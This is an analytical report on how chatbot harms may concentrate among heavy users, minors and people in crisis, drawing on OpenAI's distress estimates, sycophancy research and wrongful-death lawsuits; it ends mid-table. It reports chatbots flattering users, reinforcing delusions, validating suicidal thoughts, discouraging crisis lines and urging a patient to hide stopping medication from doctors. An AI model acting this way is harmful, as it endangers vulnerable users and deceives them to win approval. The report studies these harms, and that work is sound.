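# Concentration of chatbot harms among a small share of vulnerable users

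## What chatbot harm means and who may be at higher risk

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which developers first train to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing and then to answer questions and follow instructions. People use chatbots mostly for writing, coding and looking things up. Since 2025, though, psychiatrists, journalists and bereaved families have linked them to serious harm. Their reports describe suicides, delusions (fixed beliefs that persist despite conflicting evidence) that a chatbot reinforced, and dependence so severe that a person can hardly get through a day without the product. Many who write about these cases believe the harm is concentrated, with a small share of users, mostly heavy users, minors and people in crisis, accounting for a large share of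 it.

If chatbot harms are concentrated among a few vulnerable users, a single harm rate is hard to interpret, because chatbots that spread risk very differently among users can have the same average. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1% of a chatbot's users have a yearly risk of serious injury of 1 in 1,000, and everyone else has a risk of 1 in a million. The average risk is then about 1.1 in 100,000, the same as for a chatbot that exposes every user equally to that risk. With the first chatbot, about nine-tenths of the injuries fall on the 1%, so protecting that group would prevent most of them. With the second, there is no high-risk group to protect.

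A low rate of harm can still affect many people when a chatbot is widely used. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). By late September it cited 1.2 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, and dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) later repeated the figure. The real rate of harm is unknown, but at the invented average above, 1.2 billion users would mean about 13,000 injured people a year.

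### Assistants and companions

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude will attempt almost any task. A companion chatbot plays a lasting character, such as a friend, partner or therapist, and users come for the relationship with that character. Character.AI and Replika are the best-known examples. The difference affects exposure because a conversation with a friend has no clear end point, unlike a request for help with a spreadsheet. The two kinds of chatbot may also behave differently. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested both with simulated users in crisis and reported frequent harmful replies from the companion apps across all the simulated users.

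However, a chatbot's product category is an imperfect guide to how people use it. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much even a year before. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found users of the general-purpose Claude.ai who called the assistant "Master" or "owner" and asked its permission for basic daily decisions. A count of harm that covered only companion apps would leave those people out.

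### Sycophancy, memory and long conversations

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. For example, a chatbot is sycophantic if it confirms a frightened user's unfounded belief that the neighbours are spying on him. Agreeing with a true statement or acknowledging that a bereavement hurts is not sycophantic, because neither sacrifices accuracy or the user's interest.

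Training on user approval is one way chatbots can become sycophantic. After the initial training on text, developers typically fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward is often based on human judgements of which of two answers is better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), if people tend to prefer answers that match their own premises, the reward signal comes to favour agreement, and optimising the model for that signal exaggerates the preference.

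Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later judged that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. It had done well in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it before launch liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive feedback, then began to withdraw it within days.

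It is less clear how much sycophancy comes from approval in general. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues examined three large collections of human preferences in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) and found only a weak preference for validation. In the collection with the strongest effect, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested three open models after each stage of training and concluded that sycophancy was mostly in place before preference training began. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

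Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain part of the disagreement by separating two kinds of sycophancy. Models with no post-training already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more credence to a professor than to an unreliable source. Abandoning a correct answer because the user objects was largely absent in those models but appeared in every post-trained one. The second kind looks more worrying for a user who argues with the chatbot until it gives in. The experiments used small open models, which are a loose guide to commercial products whose reward signals outsiders cannot inspect. On balance, training on approval can produce sycophancy, as it did at OpenAI, but removing the thumbs-up data would not eliminate it.

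User approval is also a flawed safety signal because it would not reveal this kind of problem even in the conversations where it occurs. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave thumbs-up ratings at an above-baseline rate to conversations in which Claude might have distorted their beliefs, values or actions to a moderate or severe degree.

Chatbot memory, which stores facts about the user and brings them into later conversations, can also increase sycophancy. OpenAI reported that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile matching the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Earlier conversation with personal content also raised it, even when the content belonged to someone else, while long impersonal text slightly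 lowered it. The study used synthetic people and scored a single reply to each prepared message, so it does not establish what happens to a real person over months. It does suggest that chatbots may be most agreeable with the users they have the most stored information about.

Risk may also rise with conversation length. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. This is compatible with the finding by Bhattacharjee and colleagues that long impersonal text slightly reduces agreement. They inserted fixed text that the model had no part in writing and measured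 agreement, while OpenAI described the loss of a protective response in real exchanges, where each reply builds on earlier ones.

### Distress, response and injury

Reports of chatbot harm tend to conflate signs of distress in a user, a poor response by the chatbot, and real-world injury. In an example from OpenAI, a user who has not slept for two nights enthusiastically tells the chatbot that he is invincible and can drive around the clock. This is a sign of distress, even though he sounds cheerful, because it may indicate mania. OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT might miss the danger and subtly reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity, which would be a poor response. If the man then drove and crashed, which is not part of OpenAI's example, there would be an injury. But he might come to no harm after a poor response, and he could crash even after a good one.

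Sharma and colleagues came unusually close to measuring users' distress, the chatbot's responses and the effect on users in one dataset. They used an automated system to grade 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. In 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300, the exchange had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, a grade given when the chatbot confirms a delusional belief or supplies fabricated information. In 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100, there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on it.

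Dividing the last figure by the one before it would not show that most such exchanges do damage, because the researchers looked for signs of action in conversations with moderate as well as severe potential. Someone who acted on a belief was also not necessarily harmed. On the other hand, the researchers regard their figure as a probable lower bound, because a person who came to harm and never returned to the chat would leave no trace of it in the transcript.

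Most published rates measure distress, because companies can see it in their own logs. The best-known examples are OpenAI's weekly estimates of users with signs of suicidality (suicidal thoughts, plans or attempts) or psychosis. Some rates measure chatbots' responses, usually in tests with simulated users. Almost none measure injury, which would require someone to connect chat logs with hospital, police or coroners' records. Injuries are reported individually, in medical case reports and in lawsuits, a number of which a California court has gathered into one proceeding. These sources don't give the number of people among whom the injuries occurred, which is needed to calculate a rate.

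Treating signs of vulnerability or distress as a measure of harm leads to mistakes about both how much harm occurs and whether it is rising. Some of the 1 in 300 conversations with signs of severe vulnerability presumably helped the user, so that figure is far too high as a harm rate. And if a chatbot became a better listener, more people in crisis might confide in it, so the rate of distress in its conversations would rise while injuries fell.

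### Who may be at higher risk

Writers on chatbot harm usually name the same few groups as being at higher risk. Heavy users are those who spend the most time with chatbots or send the most messages, and each study sets its own cutoff. Minors are under 18. Users in crisis are currently showing signs of suicidal intent, psychosis, mania or acute distress. People prone to psychosis have had a psychotic episode, or have a condition or family history that makes one more likely, whether or not they are ill now.

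One reason to treat minors as a separate group is developmental. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) cites research in which children relied on surface cues such as confidence to decide whom to trust, and chatbots sound confident about nearly everything. The same paper notes that little research exists on how chatbots behave towards young people in vulnerable situations, so the case for treating minors separately currently rests more on plausibility than on measured rates of harm.

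The kind of psychiatric vulnerability also matters. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes tests in which chatbots talked with simulated users who had depression, mania, psychosis, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment (a pattern of anxiety or avoidance in close relationships). A chatbot may harm a psychosis-prone user by reinforcing unusual beliefs and an insecurely attached user by deepening emotional dependence, so a safeguard against one harm might do nothing to prevent the other.

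The groups overlap. A suicidal sixteen-year-old who talks to a companion chatbot for five hours a night is a minor, a heavy user and a user in crisis, so adding up the harm in each group would count her three times. The groups also differ in how easily a company can identify them. A company could in principle check a user's age. A crisis may last only a few days, so nobody can list the people in crisis in advance. Proneness to psychosis may be unknown even to the person who has it. Heavy use is the easiest to observe but perhaps the hardest to interpret, because long hours with a chatbot could be a cause or a symptom of someone's trouble.

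### Selection, amplification and dose

Suppose that injuries do turn out to cluster in these groups. That could come about in at least three ways.

Selection means that people already at risk use chatbots more, or confide in them more. Lonely and sleepless people, for example, have time to fill and a reason to talk. In that case, the chatbot may not have made anyone worse, and some of the injuries would have happened without it. If selection fully explained the harms, users would fare no worse than similar people who had never used a chatbot.

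Amplification means that the chatbot worsens a risk the person already has. Sycophancy is the obvious mechanism, because an agreeable reply that only flatters one user may confirm another's delusion. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) discusses "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops", in which well-meant conversational habits reinforce an underlying psychological risk over many turns. If amplification occurs, vulnerable users should fare worse than similar people who don't use chatbots, and this gap should be wider than the one between other users and non-users, even at equal hours of use.

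The dose explanation is that risk grows with use, for ordinary people as well as vulnerable ones. It fits OpenAI's admission about long conversations. If it is right, giving randomly chosen people more chatbot time in an experiment should leave them worse off, and heavy users should be at higher risk even with no prior history of problems.

Selection, amplification and dose can all be true explanations at once, but the remedy depends on which one dominates. Selection would call for better routes to human help, amplification for different replies to vulnerable people, and dose for limits on time spent with the chatbot. Observational data rarely separate the three. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for distortion rose fairly steadily with the user's vulnerability, attachment to the chatbot and reliance on it. Amplification would produce that pattern, but so would selection, if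 distressed people arrive with distorted beliefs and ask the chatbot to confirm them, or dose, if attachment and reliance build up over hours of use.

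## Why per-message, per-conversation and per-user rates differ

Researchers can calculate a rate of distress or harm per message, per conversation or per user. The choice matters a great deal for chatbots because one person may send two messages a week and another a thousand. OpenAI reported each of its best-known estimates both as a share of weekly ChatGPT users and as a share of messages, and the user share is three to seven times the message share.

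### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated that, in a given week, about 0.07% of active users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. About 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.05% of messages contained suicidal indicators. Another 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which OpenAI calls emotional reliance. Its examples include an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

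OpenAI described these as initial estimates that might change materially as its definitions, methods and users changed. It warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in method can shift the numbers a lot. The main reason, given in a footnote, is that its detection system must trade precision (the share of flagged conversations that really are unsafe) against recall (the share of unsafe conversations that it catches). OpenAI accepted some false alarms to get useful recall, and compared the result to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It published neither the precision nor the recall, so outsiders can't tell whether the true shares are higher or lower than it estimated.

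The user and message figures for psychosis and mania use the same definition, as do those for emotional reliance, but the two suicide figures use different ones. The user figure covers only explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit indicators and suicidal ideation, which can mean thinking about suicide without any plan. A message hinting that the writer's family would be better off without him might therefore raise the message share but not the user share.

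In *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, Platformer's columnist hoped for updated figures in six months or a year. A year later, OpenAI does not seem to have published any. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compared how often new and old models gave undesired replies but gave no new figures for the share of users or messages. The newest mental health results in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* come from tests in which newer models followed OpenAI's safety policies in roughly 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, against 86% for an earlier model. OpenAI's first report on teenagers covered time spent and study habits, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. Even a new estimate might not show whether distress had become more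 or less common, since OpenAI warned in 2025 that later measurements might not be comparable.

### From shares to people and messages

Journalists converted the percentages into counts within a day or so. Platformer applied the user shares to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental* applied the message shares to 18 billion messages a week. The last column below is the message count divided by the user count.

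| Sign of distress | Weekly users | People | Messages | Number of messages | Flagged messages per flagged user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million | 3.2 |
| Suicidality (definitions differ) | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 9 million | 7.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million | 4.5 |

The message and user totals come from different months. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 billion messages a week for July 2025, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. That is 25.7 messages per user, whereas dividing 18 billion by October's 800 million users gives 22.5. If users sent as many messages each in October as in July, the October total was closer to 20.6 billion, and the average user with signs of psychosis or mania sent 3.7 flagged messages rather than 3.2.

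Rounding makes a bigger difference. A published figure of 0.01% could represent anything from 0.005% to 0.015%. With rounding in the user share as well, the number of flagged messages per flagged user could be anywhere from 1.5 to 5.2, so "about three" is a fair but rough summary.

Gizmodo also added the three groups together and got nearly three million people. That total is too high if anyone belongs to more than one group, and OpenAI noted that some users showed signs of several risks at once, such as self-harm and emotional reliance. The number of distinct users is between 1.2 million, if one group contains the other two, and 2.96 million, if the groups don't overlap. One person may also count as two users by having two accounts or using two devices while logged out, so Chatterji and colleagues expected their count of accounts to be somewhat higher than the number of people. If a man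 confides in ChatGPT on his private account and writes reports on another, only one of his two accounts will show signs of distress.

The user share is higher than the message share because a single flagged message is enough to make someone a flagged user, and the average user sends more than twenty messages a week. When both shares use the same definition, the relationship is:

user share = message share × messages per user ÷ flagged messages per flagged user

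For psychosis and mania, that is 0.01% × 22.5 ÷ 3.2, or about 0.07%. Working out how many people a message share represents requires both of the other numbers, and companies rarely publish either.

### Whether flagged messages cluster in a few people

By a rough test using the same numbers, messages showing signs of psychosis or mania seem to come from fewer people than chance would produce. If every user sent 22.5 messages a week and every message had the same 0.01% chance of showing these signs, the chance that a user sends at least one such message would be 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^22.5, or about 0.22%. That would be 1.8 million people, nearly all with a single flagged message. OpenAI's estimate was 0.07%, about a third as many. Even if the true message share were only 0.005%, the bottom of the rounding range, 0.11% of users would send at least one by chance.

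Flags are so rare that unequal use hardly changes the share of users flagged by chance, even though someone who sends thousands of messages can collect several. Suppose a tenth of users send nine-tenths of the messages, or about 200 each a week. Each of them would still expect only 0.02 flags, and flags spread at random would again reach about 0.22% of users. For volume alone to explain three flags per person, a typical flagged user would have to send around 30,000 messages a week, or three a minute, day and night.

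Unequal use causes bigger errors in conclusions about who the flagged users are. In the same example, the heavy tenth would make up about 90% of the flagged users because they had more chances to be flagged, even though none of their messages was any riskier than anyone else's. So if heavy users make up most of a list of flagged accounts, that does not show that they are more vulnerable. The share of each person's conversations that a classifier (an automated labelling system) flags is stronger evidence. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), most of the power users studied rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers for emotional content, while the top tenth did so regularly.

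A more basic weakness of the test is that almost any subject would fail it. Someone planning a holiday sends several messages about it, and a frightened man who believes his neighbours are spying on him will probably send several about that. Three flagged messages could come from one short exchange. The labelling method may add to this clustering. Chatterji and colleagues gave their classifiers the ten preceding messages as context for each message. If OpenAI's distress classifiers work in a similar way, one alarming message could cause the next few to be flagged as well.

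An average of three also does not show how the messages are distributed among the 560,000 people. Each person might have sent about three, or 5,600 of them might have sent 125 each and the rest two each, for about the same total. In the second case, 1% of an already small group would have sent more than a third of the flagged messages. OpenAI's two percentages are compatible with both distributions.

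The test is worthless for suicidality, though it appears to give a much more dramatic result, because OpenAI's message figure includes implicit signs and its user figure doesn't. If the 0.05% of messages that were flagged were spread randomly across users, they would reach about 1.1% of users, seven times OpenAI's 0.15%. But if only one flagged message in seven or eight contained an explicit indicator of planning or intent, random spread of those messages alone would produce the 0.15%. OpenAI's wording also suggests that it labelled whole conversations for the user figure and single messages for the message figure, so the two may differ in method too.

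### Random messages and random users

A random sample of messages will come mostly from heavy users, while a random sample of users will consist mostly of light ones. For example, *Experiences from Integrating Large Language Model Chatbots into the Classroom* (2024), a study from before chatbots were as widespread as they are now, reports that 18 of the 214 students who used a course chatbot sent more than half of the messages, and 129 sent fewer than ten each.

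Long tails of this kind also appear in experiments. The 981 participants in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) averaged 5.32 minutes a day on ChatGPT, but most spent relatively little time and a minority spent far more.

In data from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that people who were active on more days also held more conversations per day and sent more messages in each conversation. These differences multiply, so someone with five times as many active days as another user, twice as many conversations per day and twice as many messages per conversation would appear twenty times as often in a random sample of messages. The pattern did not fully hold in WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users of another chatbot agreed to share. There, these measures jumped between people active on one day and people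 active on two or more, but did not keep rising with further active days.

Sampling messages instead of users can change the measured rate of harm as well as the mix of users in the sample. Suppose the heaviest tenth of users send nine-tenths of all messages, and 1% of the chatbot's replies to them are harmful, compared with 0.1% of its replies to everyone else. In a random sample of replies, 0.91% would be harmful. Calculating each user's rate and then averaging across users would give 0.19%, because nine in ten users are light users. These are the rates for the average reply and the average user, and both are lower than the heavy users' rate of 1%.

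Chatterji and colleagues drew two samples from a group of about 130,000 ChatGPT users. The first, of 1.58 million messages, represented each user in proportion to how many messages they sent. The second took at most six messages from each user. In the first sample, a person who sent 600 messages therefore counted a hundred times as much as a person who sent six, while in the second they counted equally.

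The paper left out people who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users, deleted conversations, deactivated or banned accounts, and anyone who had opted out of sharing messages for model training. These exclusions were reasonable for a study of how adults use ChatGPT, but a study of vulnerable users that made them would miss minors and conversations about suicide that people deleted out of shame. OpenAI has not said whether its October 2025 estimates used the same exclusions.

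### Weekly shares and yearly shares

OpenAI's user shares describe one week. Epidemiologists would call them prevalence, the share of people in some state during a period, as opposed to incidence, the rate at which new cases arise. Weekly prevalence can't be converted into yearly prevalence without knowing how many of the same people reappear from week to week.

The yearly share of users flagged for signs of psychosis or mania depends heavily on whether the same people are flagged each week. Assume for simplicity that the same 800 million people use ChatGPT every week of the year. If the 560,000 flagged users are the same people each week, the yearly share is also 0.07%. If they are entirely different people each week, it is 52 times as high, about 3.6%, or 29 million people. If each person shows signs for four weeks and then stops for good, about 140,000 new people appear each week, and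 the yearly total is about 7.7 million, just under 1%.

If the same 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, OpenAI could in principle direct lasting help to them. If instead 29 million people had brief episodes over the year, there would be no stable group to protect, and safeguards would have to work the first time each person needed them. OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing how many weeks per year each flagged account shows these signs, provided it keeps the labels for long enough.

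Comparisons with population surveys have the same problem. Platformer set OpenAI's estimates beside a finding that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. The gap between that figure and OpenAI's 0.15% doesn't show that ChatGPT's users are unusually untroubled. The survey figure covers a year, one country and a high-risk age group, and it counts serious thoughts that people report when asked. OpenAI's covers a week and users worldwide, and it counts only those who typed explicit signs of planning or intent to a chatbot.

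The share of messages that are flagged depends little on the length of the window, because each message counts once. If nothing else changed, 0.01% of messages in a week would still be 0.01% of messages over a year. The share of users would grow, since more people would have had time to send a flagged message. The ratio between the two shares therefore also depends on the window, and they would be closer together in a one-day analysis than in OpenAI's one-week analysis.

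A figure can be nearly impossible to interpret without its time window. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that fewer than 2% chat for more than three hours straight. The Straits Times, which carried the figures from Reuters, did not give the period for the 2% figure. If nearly 2% of teenagers chatted for three hours every day, they would add about 3.6 minutes to the average and account for roughly a quarter of all teenage use. If they did so once in several months, those sessions would make up very little of the total.

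### How an average rate falls while injuries rise

Dilution happens when added low-risk use lowers an average rate without reducing harm. Suppose the earlier hypothetical chatbot, whose injuries fall mostly on 1% of its users, has a million users. The company then launches a popular homework tool that triples the number of low-risk users and does nothing for the high-risk ones.

| | Users | Injuries per 100,000 users | Injuries a year |
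|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk users, before and after | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Low-risk users, before | 990,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| All users, before | 1,000,000 | 1.1 | 11 |
| Low-risk users, after | 2,970,000 | 0.1 | 3 |
| All users, after | 2,980,000 | 0.44 | 13 |

The average rate falls by 60%, although no user is safer and the number of injuries rises from 11 to 13. If another company keeps its million users and introduces a safeguard that halves the risk to the high-risk group, its injuries fall from 11 to 6, but its average rate falls by only 45%. A regulator who ranked the two companies by improvement in the average rate would put the homework tool ahead of the safeguard. A separate rate for the high-risk group would reveal the error if the group's members could be identified.

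ChatGPT's growth could have diluted the weekly rate on this scale. Its weekly users went from 800 million at the time of the estimates to the 1.2 billion that OpenAI cited in September 2026. If none of the additional 400 million showed signs of psychosis or mania and nothing changed for the others, the weekly share would have dropped by a third, from 0.07% to under 0.05%, while the number of people affected stayed at 560,000. If the newcomers resembled the existing users, the share would have stayed at 0.07% and the number would have risen to 840,000. A new percentage from OpenAI would therefore be hard to interpret without a breakdown by how long people had been using the product. Chatterji and colleagues give some reason to expect newcomers to differ, since they found that people who signed up earlier consistently sent more messages per day than later arrivals.

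Per-message rates can fall even if no new users arrive, because existing users may find more uses for the chatbot. Chatterji and colleagues counted 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2.6 billion a year later, and found that use had grown within every sign-up cohort. If messages from people in crisis had only doubled over that year, their share of all messages would have fallen by about two-thirds.

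Counting only the conversations in which something could go wrong keeps unrelated ones, such as recipe requests, from diluting the rate. OpenAI did this when it reported a 65% drop in the rate of replies that fell short of its standards in challenging mental health conversations. It did not give the starting rate, so the drop might have been from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. The company also decides which conversations count as challenging, and a broader definition that included easier ones would dilute the rate.

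### What each unit is good for

Rates per message suit questions about the chatbot's behaviour, because the developer controls each reply and can compare two versions of a model on similar traffic. But they need very large samples. A million random messages would contain only about 100 with signs of psychosis or mania, and a decent chatbot would answer most of those acceptably, so a comparison would depend on a handful of bad replies. OpenAI's early live comparisons of GPT-5.1 with the preceding models had wide error bars for this reason. GPT-5.1 Instant seemed somewhat worse than its immediate predecessor on emotional reliance, but with low statistical confidence.

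Some dangers also can't be recognized from a single message. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. A count of alarming messages would miss that request, and so would a count of bad replies if the judge saw only the request and the reply.

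Rates per conversation capture harm that builds up over many messages better than rates per message do, because whoever labels the conversation can see the build-up. Sharma and colleagues used this unit when they graded Claude.ai conversations. But conversations have no standard size. A single question about a train timetable counts as one, and so does a 400-message argument. A user can also split one long exchange into ten conversations by opening new chats, while a companion app that keeps one running thread might record a single conversation per user for years. Comparing conversation rates between such products would be close to meaningless. Conversation rates can also miss some dangers. OpenAI acknowledged that warning signs can be spread over separate conversations that each look harmless, and in 2026 it began giving ChatGPT short notes on earlier safety-relevant exchanges so it could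 connect them.

Rates per user are the natural choice for injuries, because individual people are hospitalised or die and public health statistics count people. These rates need a stated time window and some check on duplicate accounts. They also don't account for how much each person used the chatbot, which can reverse a comparison. If heavy users send 100 times as many messages as light users and suffer ten times as many injuries per person, their injury rate is ten times as high per user but one-tenth as high per message. The per-user rate is the better one for finding out who gets hurt and where protection would prevent the most injuries. Neither rate shows whether an extra hour with the chatbot adds to the danger, because heavy users may have differed from light users before they started using it.

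## Lawsuits and press reports as a sample of cases

Outsiders have almost no published injury rates, so they rely on individual cases, and the most detailed ones come from lawsuits. Survivors or bereaved relatives file a complaint describing the conversations, and journalists report on it. The complaint gives one side's account, and its claims are allegations until the company concedes them or a court accepts them. Often the company has not yet responded in court when the first stories appear.

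### The best-known cases

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14 after using a companion chatbot from Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) reports the most important ruling at that stage, which treated the chatbot as a product rather than speech. Under product liability law, a plaintiff can win by proving that a defective design caused an injury. American law protects speech so strongly that treating the chatbot as speech might have ended much of the case.

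Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, in what their law firm, Edelson (2026), calls the first wrongful-death suit against the company. They allege that GPT-4o made their son psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. RadarOnline's *Full Story of How ChatGPT Is Facing Lawsuits* (2026), a tabloid's list of cases, reports that OpenAI has expressed sympathy and disputed parts of the account.

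On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits for six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide (Fortune, 2025). The dead were Amaurie Lacey (17), Zane Shamblin (23), Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti (48). The survivors, Jacob Irwin (30), Hannah Madden (32) and Allan Brooks (48), allege AI-associated delusions, meaning delusions that a chatbot reportedly started, shaped or reinforced. The Tech Justice Law Project's summary, *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025), lists involuntary commitment, damage to professional reputations and debt among the consequences.

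Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2025. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* reports his mother's claim that ChatGPT went from being a useful tool to a confidant and then a kind of therapist. She alleges that it presented death as peaceful to Gordon, who had told it about his mental health struggles in detail. OpenAI called the death "very tragic" and said it was reviewing the filings.

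Alice Carrier, a web developer from Montreal, died by suicide in 2025, and her mother sued in June 2026. Carrier began using ChatGPT in 2023 for technical troubleshooting and began telling it about her suicidal thoughts the next year (Hamit, 2026). Her mother alleges that ChatGPT at first referred Carrier to emergency services, but that later updates made it sound more human, deepened the exchanges and led it to discourage the use of crisis lines. OpenAI replied that the conversations took place on an older version that is no longer available.

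Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026. In LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his family says that for nearly three years he occasionally asked ChatGPT about homework, cameras and hiking routes. In January 2026 he began asking it about Stoic philosophy. His parents allege that over the next three months it steered him towards nihilism, and that it presented suicide in a harmful way although it had information that he was 15. They also allege that on 30 March, 23 days before he died, he asked it directly about ending his life, and that it alerted no one.

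One recent suit concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy whose death in February 2026 was not a suicide. Her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a plan for her to stop taking her seizure medication and urged her not to tell her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since discontinued.

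OpenAI generally argues that people should reserve judgement. In February 2026, it wrote that these cases involve many circumstances that initial filings often leave out. That is a fair warning about any complaint, but it also applies to the company's short statements, since they don't usually contest particular exchanges.

### Why the counts differ

In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy approved the coordination of 12 suits from several California courts, so that one judge could manage them together. Press reports gave different numbers. *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (Daily Journal, 2026) gave 13, perhaps by including a suit that the judge had declined to add because he had no evidence of proper notice. A month later, *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving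 ChatGPT* (Mealey's, 2026) gave an initial batch of 10. *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (MLex, 2026) had the right number but described all 12 as wrongful-death suits, although Madden, Brooks and Irwin, the users in three of them, are alive.

The proceeding has grown since then. Carrier's lawyers counted 18 similar suits in June 2026, and Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 on 1 December. That figure comes from a single unsigned local story, so it is less reliable than the 12 in the court's order. Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the cases, in which the families argue that ChatGPT is a product and OpenAI argues that it is a service and therefore outside product liability law. When the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for coordination in November 2025, they wrote that no product liability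 case over chatbot harm had gone to trial.

Court papers need checking too. The lawyers' petition gives Enneking's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another. It lists a wrongful-death claim for Madden, who survived, and dates the Raine suit to August 2026, nine months after the petition itself. It also attributes an "AI-related delusional disorder" to all eight people it covers, so a count of AI-associated delusions based on that label would include every case. One of the eight is Raine, whose parents' main allegations, according to their own law firm, concern dependence and suicidality.

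A bigger problem is that the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the number of injured users. On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed and injured people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Michigan Public (2026) reported that families had filed seven suits accusing OpenAI of negligence, because the company had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence and had not told the authorities. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (OPB, 2026) reported that more suits followed in September, and OpenAI disputes their allegations about its internal decisions. One person's conversations therefore led to more than seven suits, on behalf of victims whose own use of ChatGPT is irrelevant.

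The lawsuits of October 2026 show the same problem. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted 13 complaints in two days. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, and one was a proposed class action over children's data. Only four, including the Habib suit, added a person with an alleged injury to the record.

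### What the cases have in common

The table covers the best-known cases. Apart from OpenAI's statement that Carrier used an older version of ChatGPT, the details come from the plaintiffs' side or from press accounts of their claims.

| Person | Age | Chatbot | Outcome | Earlier difficulties | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer III | 14 | Character.AI | Suicide | – | – |
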